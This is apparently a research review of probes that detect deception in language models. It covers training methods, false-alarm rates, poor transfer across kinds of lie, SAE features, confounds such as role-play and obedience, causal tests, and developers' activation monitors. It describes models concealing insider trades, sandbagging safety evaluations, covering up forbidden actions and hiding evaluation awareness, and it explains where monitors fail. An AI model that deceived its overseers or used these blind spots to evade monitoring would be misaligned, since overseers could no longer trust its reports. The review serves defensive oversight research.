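In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes to detect strategic deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes their main method. Goldowsky-Dill's team took simple factual statements, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, and inserted each as the model's response to two instructions. One instruction told the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other a deceptive one. The team then trained a logistic regression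 to predict the instruction from the model's activations.

Both versions contain the same words, so the probe couldn't rely on the response's wording. The last five tokens, which usually reveal whether the statement is true, were also dropped. The probe therefore had to learn how the instruction changed the model's state as the model processed the statement.

The probe achieved AUROCs above 0.96 on scenarios in which a model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation (sandbagging), although it was trained on one-sentence facts. The activations in these scenarios must share something with those that follow an instruction to deceive. But the probe sometimes flagged honest responses, and later work found that it often flagged fiction and role-play, so it may partly separate factual from creative writing.

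A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe meant to detect falsification by AI agents that use tools. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8 per cent of the deceptive runs at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent on neutral turns, and 18.9 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent.

Suppose a monitor with these rates scores 100,000 responses, of which 100 are deceptive. At the looser threshold it catches 57 of them and raises 1,998 false alarms, so fewer than 3 per cent of its alerts are correct. The stricter threshold halves the false alarms but catches only 19 deceptive responses, so an even smaller share of alerts is correct.

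Gemini produced the deceptive runs in this test, but the probe used activations from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the transcripts. The probe therefore can't have detected an intention in Gemini's activations, and must have responded to something GLM represents when it processes a record of falsification. A probe on the model that wrote the text might rely on the same kind of representation.

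### The wording of the contrast

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to find out which choices affect a probe's performance. The pair of instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variance, compared with 2.7 per cent for the layer and 2.5 per cent for the set of facts. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0 per cent.

They conclude that such probes detect deceptive intent instead of particular content. But the wording of the instructions would also dominate if each probe mostly learned features of its own instructions. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found something close to this in probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, then combined them into 36 contrasts around identical tasks. Directions computed from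 the same contrast on different halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different contrasts had a similarity of 0.37. If deception probes behave the same way, a direction named "deception" may largely reflect how one researcher phrased the instructions.

Natarajan and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets with the default Apollo instructions. Scores ranged from 0.984, when a prompt told the model to lie, to 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict what they know. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the MASK score to 0.697. Choosing the best of 16 deception-specific probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

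That average is partly the result of choosing the best probes using the test data. But the probe that scored best on one half of a dataset also scored best on the other half 45 per cent of the time, compared with 6.25 per cent expected by chance, so at least part of the benefit of matching a probe to a kind of deception is real.

### Transfer between kinds of lie

Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection by Kretschmar and colleagues, sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by the belief that the lie contradicts. Existing detectors that worked on one kind often failed on another, particularly when the transcript alone didn't give the lie away. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, used four of its datasets:

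- The model tries to convince a user of a false claim about itself, such as that it is human.
- The model denies knowing the user's gender, which it has learned but must keep secret.
- The model picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question because the right one would assist a harmful project.
- The model denies knowing how to carry out a hazardous task.

The probes were trained largely on DolusChat, a set of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. In Mistral Small 24B, a logistic probe two-thirds of the way through the model had an AUROC of 0.84 on the model's false claims about itself but only 0.56 on the secrets it kept. The AUROC fell to 0.31 on wrong answers to harmful questions and to 0.13 on denials of hazardous knowledge. The original Liars' Bench study reported a similar AUROC of 0.12 on denials in Llama 3.3 70B.

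An AUROC of 0.13 means that an honest response scores higher than a denial 87 per cent of the time, so the probe separates the two consistently but ranks them backwards. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a denial under safety pressure in the opposite way to a plain fabrication. Alternatively, the probe may respond to something other than deception, such as a reply's caution. Denying hazardous knowledge sounds much like properly refusing to help.

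Neither probing at a different depth nor training on more varied data solved the problem. On wrong answers to harmful questions, a probe one-fifth of the way through Mistral scored 0.64, better than the deeper probe. Training on all three kinds of lie together was not the best option for any dataset.

### Dense activations and SAE features

Moustafa and colleagues also tested whether a sparse autoencoder makes deception easier to detect. They trained the same types of probe on the activations of Gemma-2-27B at layer 31 and on the corresponding strengths of 131,072 SAE features. The table gives the AUROC of the logistic probe. The last column is for a reference probe, trained and tested on separate halves of the same dataset. It uses the dense activations after a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive.

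| Kind of lie | Dense activations | SAE features | Reference probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Kept secrets | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Wrong answers to harmful questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Denials of hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The similarity between the first two columns is less surprising because an SAE's reconstruction, x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec, is linear in the feature strengths f. A linear probe on x̂ computes

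w·x̂ = (W_decᵀw)·f + w·b_dec,

which is itself a linear probe on the features. Any linear probe on x̂ therefore has an exact counterpart on f. The SAE can hurt by leaving information out of x̂. It can help by making a simple solution easier to find, or because its thresholds let the probe express some nonlinear rules.

The results barely support Moustafa and colleagues' claim that the two harm-pressure datasets are the main exception, where SAE features improved some scores. On wrong answers to harmful questions, no probe trained on DolusChat gained more than 0.01 AUROC from SAE features. On denials, every probe had a lower AUROC with SAE features. One nonlinear probe caught more of the denials at the default threshold, 36 per cent instead of 20, but the plain logistic probe caught only 13 per cent instead of 32. A change at one threshold may also reflect a shift in all the scores. The largest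 AUROC gain was outside the harm-pressure datasets, on a model's false claims about itself, where the difference-in-means probe improved from 0.53 to 0.63.

The experiment doesn't show whether a few SAE features carry the information about deception, because the probes could use every feature. A researcher could test this by giving the probe more and more features and recording its accuracy at each step. If the concept were spread evenly over 400 independent features, as in the earlier example, a probe with 16 of them would be right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for a probe with all 400.

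An auditor who prefers to watch a single feature labeled "deception" could miss some lies. The label could be misleading, as one was in the hospital notes, and even an accurately labeled feature might not be active in every kind of lie.

### The directions that transfer

The reference probes score well above the transferred ones, so the activations contain information that the transferred probes miss. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) examines why, using one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and four of Apollo's datasets. Yoo and Skapars trained probes on role-play scenarios and tested them on sandbagging and on two stages of the insider-trading scenario, in which the model first reports its trade and then answers a follow-up question about it.

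The principal components of the activations are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them. Using only the first 100 components, probes trained directly on the test scenarios reached AUROCs of 0.869 to 0.950. The ordinary role-play probe reached only 0.606 on sandbagging and 0.706 on the trading reports.

A greedy search then added one component at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the AUROC on the new scenario. The probe's weights still came only from role-play data. The search raised the AUROC by more than 0.2 in both cases, using an average of 14 components for sandbagging and 15 for the trading reports. Choosing the components that the original probe weighted most heavily brought no such improvement.

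A probe can do better with fewer directions. For example, suppose one direction separates deceptive from honest responses by 1 standard deviation in every setting. A second direction reflects the template of the training prompts and separates the training responses by 3 standard deviations. The best probe for the training data gives the second direction three times as much weight as the first.

| Directions used | Training data | New data, template uninformative | New data, template reversed to −1 |
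|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| General direction only | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Dropping the template makes the probe look much worse in training but better everywhere else. The last column shows that a probe can score well below 0.5 even though it contains a direction that works.

The greedy search uses labelled examples of the new kind of deception, which an auditor may not have. Yoo and Skapars therefore gave a language model the training responses that scored highest and lowest on each component, and asked it to describe the component and rate how well the contrast would generalise. A probe with the 19 top-rated components reached 0.881 on the trading reports, closing 78 per cent of the gap to the greedy search. On sandbagging it reached only 0.662, closing 25 per cent of the gap.

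The 8 to 15 components in the greedy solutions are enough for a probe trained on one dataset to work on another, but their number is not a measure of how many directions the model uses to represent deception.

### False statements, role-play and intent

Probes have difficulty detecting deception partly because deception is hard to label. A model can say something false by mistake, without lying. A model that plays a flat-earther at the user's request contradicts what it would normally say, but it doesn't mislead the user about what it is doing. A model that hides an illegal trade from its manager does intend to mislead, or at least behaves as though it does, and it could do this with a true but incomplete account.

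von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's default belief, meaning what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. Under this definition, the flat-earther is lying. They justify the choice on safety grounds, since a user who receives false content may come to harm whatever the reason for it.

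The researchers collected 8,916 responses from three models, half of them truthful answers from the default assistant and half false answers from 15 characters, including a conspiracy theorist and a medieval physician. At first, each response kept the prompt that produced it, so a probe could succeed by telling the prompts apart. They then placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt. A third test compared correct answers that broke an instruction with false answers that followed it. For example, one prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]".

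The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. A high AUROC means the probe ranks true answers as more honest than false ones.

| Probe's training data | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo: honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo: role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
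| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An ideal intent probe would have an AUROC of about 0.5 on the flat-earther answers, because neither answer deceives a user who asked for a flat-earther. The probe's 0.438 is close to that, so it is less of a failure than it appears. The same reasoning doesn't explain the 0.170 in the last column. Neither sum involves an intention to deceive, yet the probe consistently ranks the correct one as less honest. It seems to respond partly to whether the model obeys its instructions.

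Natarajan and colleagues found a similar error with a prompt that casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation. When the model truthfully answered a damaging question about the 737 MAX, the default probe flagged the answer as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may flag truthful answers when the role calls for a lie. A probe built from instructions to tell overt lies classified the same answer correctly.

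Von Klinski and colleagues trained their new probe on simple facts and on questions where the system prompt requires the wrong answer, so its perfect score on the obedience test is expected. Its score of 0.976 with shared character prompts is more informative. Of these probes, it is the best at detecting answers that contradict the default assistant, but it would also flag every false line that a user asked the model to speak as an actor or a novelist's character.

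In one Liars' Bench dataset, a model has to keep a user's gender secret and denies knowing it. This is lying by most definitions, but the model's aim may be to follow an instruction about privacy. A probe that failed on this dataset could be a poor lie detector or a good detector of some narrower kind of intent.

### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

None of these detection results shows that the probe's direction influences the model's answer. Moustafa and colleagues describe causal evidence from inference-time intervention, a method that shifts activations along learned truthful directions in a few attention heads. The method substantially improved truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual questions. This shows that shifting activations along these directions can change the model's answers, but not that the unmodified model uses the directions.

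Yoo and Skapars state that they did not remove their components while the model was running, so their descriptions of what each one encodes are not causal claims. Moustafa and colleagues did remove directions, using iterative nullspace projection, but they measured the effect only on detection, not on the model's behaviour. A probe for Mistral's false claims about itself scored 0.84 before the removal and 0.82 after. They take this as a sign that the signal is partly distributed. If so, erasing a single probe direction might not change the model's answers even if the model relied on the rest of the signal.

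The state-replacement test used for sycophancy would be a better test for deception. In the insider-trading scenario, a researcher could take a run where the model is about to conceal the trade and replace only the probe's coordinate with its value from a run where the model is about to confess. If the model then confessed more often, and replacing unrelated directions of similar variation had no such effect, the coordinate would carry part of the difference between the two runs. Replacing the whole state would show how much of that difference the coordinate misses.

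### Where developers stand

Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises problems of this kind. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team has moved from trying to understand neural networks fully to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Another is that investigations of real incidents, including cyber exploits against outside systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic already runs activation-based monitors in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also wants to be able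 to determine rigorously why a model took a harmful action.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders do not require researchers to choose labels in advance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

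The training directly rewards accurate reconstruction but not faithful explanations, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods. A description can suggest a motive that nobody thought to look for, but showing that the motive affected the answer still requires an intervention.

### From a score to the reason for an answer

Suppose a trading model tells its manager that it bought shares because of market trends, and a deception probe flags the reply. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more often the probe flags deceptive replies than honest ones. At the rates reported in *AgentDecept*, 56.8 per cent for deceptive replies and 2 per cent for honest ones, a flag multiplies the odds of deception by about 28. If the probability of deception was already 20 per cent based on the logs and the model's earlier messages, the flag would raise it to 88 per cent.

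That calculation assumes that the probe's errors are unrelated to the other evidence and that its false-alarm rate applies to this kind of reply. An honest trading model under pressure from its manager may trigger the probe far more often than ordinary conversation does. If the false-alarm rate for such replies were 30 per cent, the same alert would raise the probability from 20 to only 32 per cent. The auditor should therefore calibrate the probe on honest replies in the same scenario.

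Only a probe score taken before the reply begins could reflect a cause of the model's decision to give that reply, and even that score could be a side effect of the real cause. A score averaged over the reply includes tokens that come after the model has started to write something false, when the activations may just reflect the false words. A score taken at a follow-up question comes even later.

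To show that the model concealed the trade in order to mislead, the auditor would first check that it can state the real reason for the trade when it has no incentive to lie. She would then remove the incentive from the original setting, for example by making the trade legal, and sample many replies. A large fall in false explanations would show that the incentive affected the answer. If the probe's score before the reply also fell, and restoring the probe's coordinate brought back some of the false explanations, that coordinate would plausibly mediate the incentive's effect. These results would make the score on the original reply part of a causal argument, rather than only a reason to run the tests.
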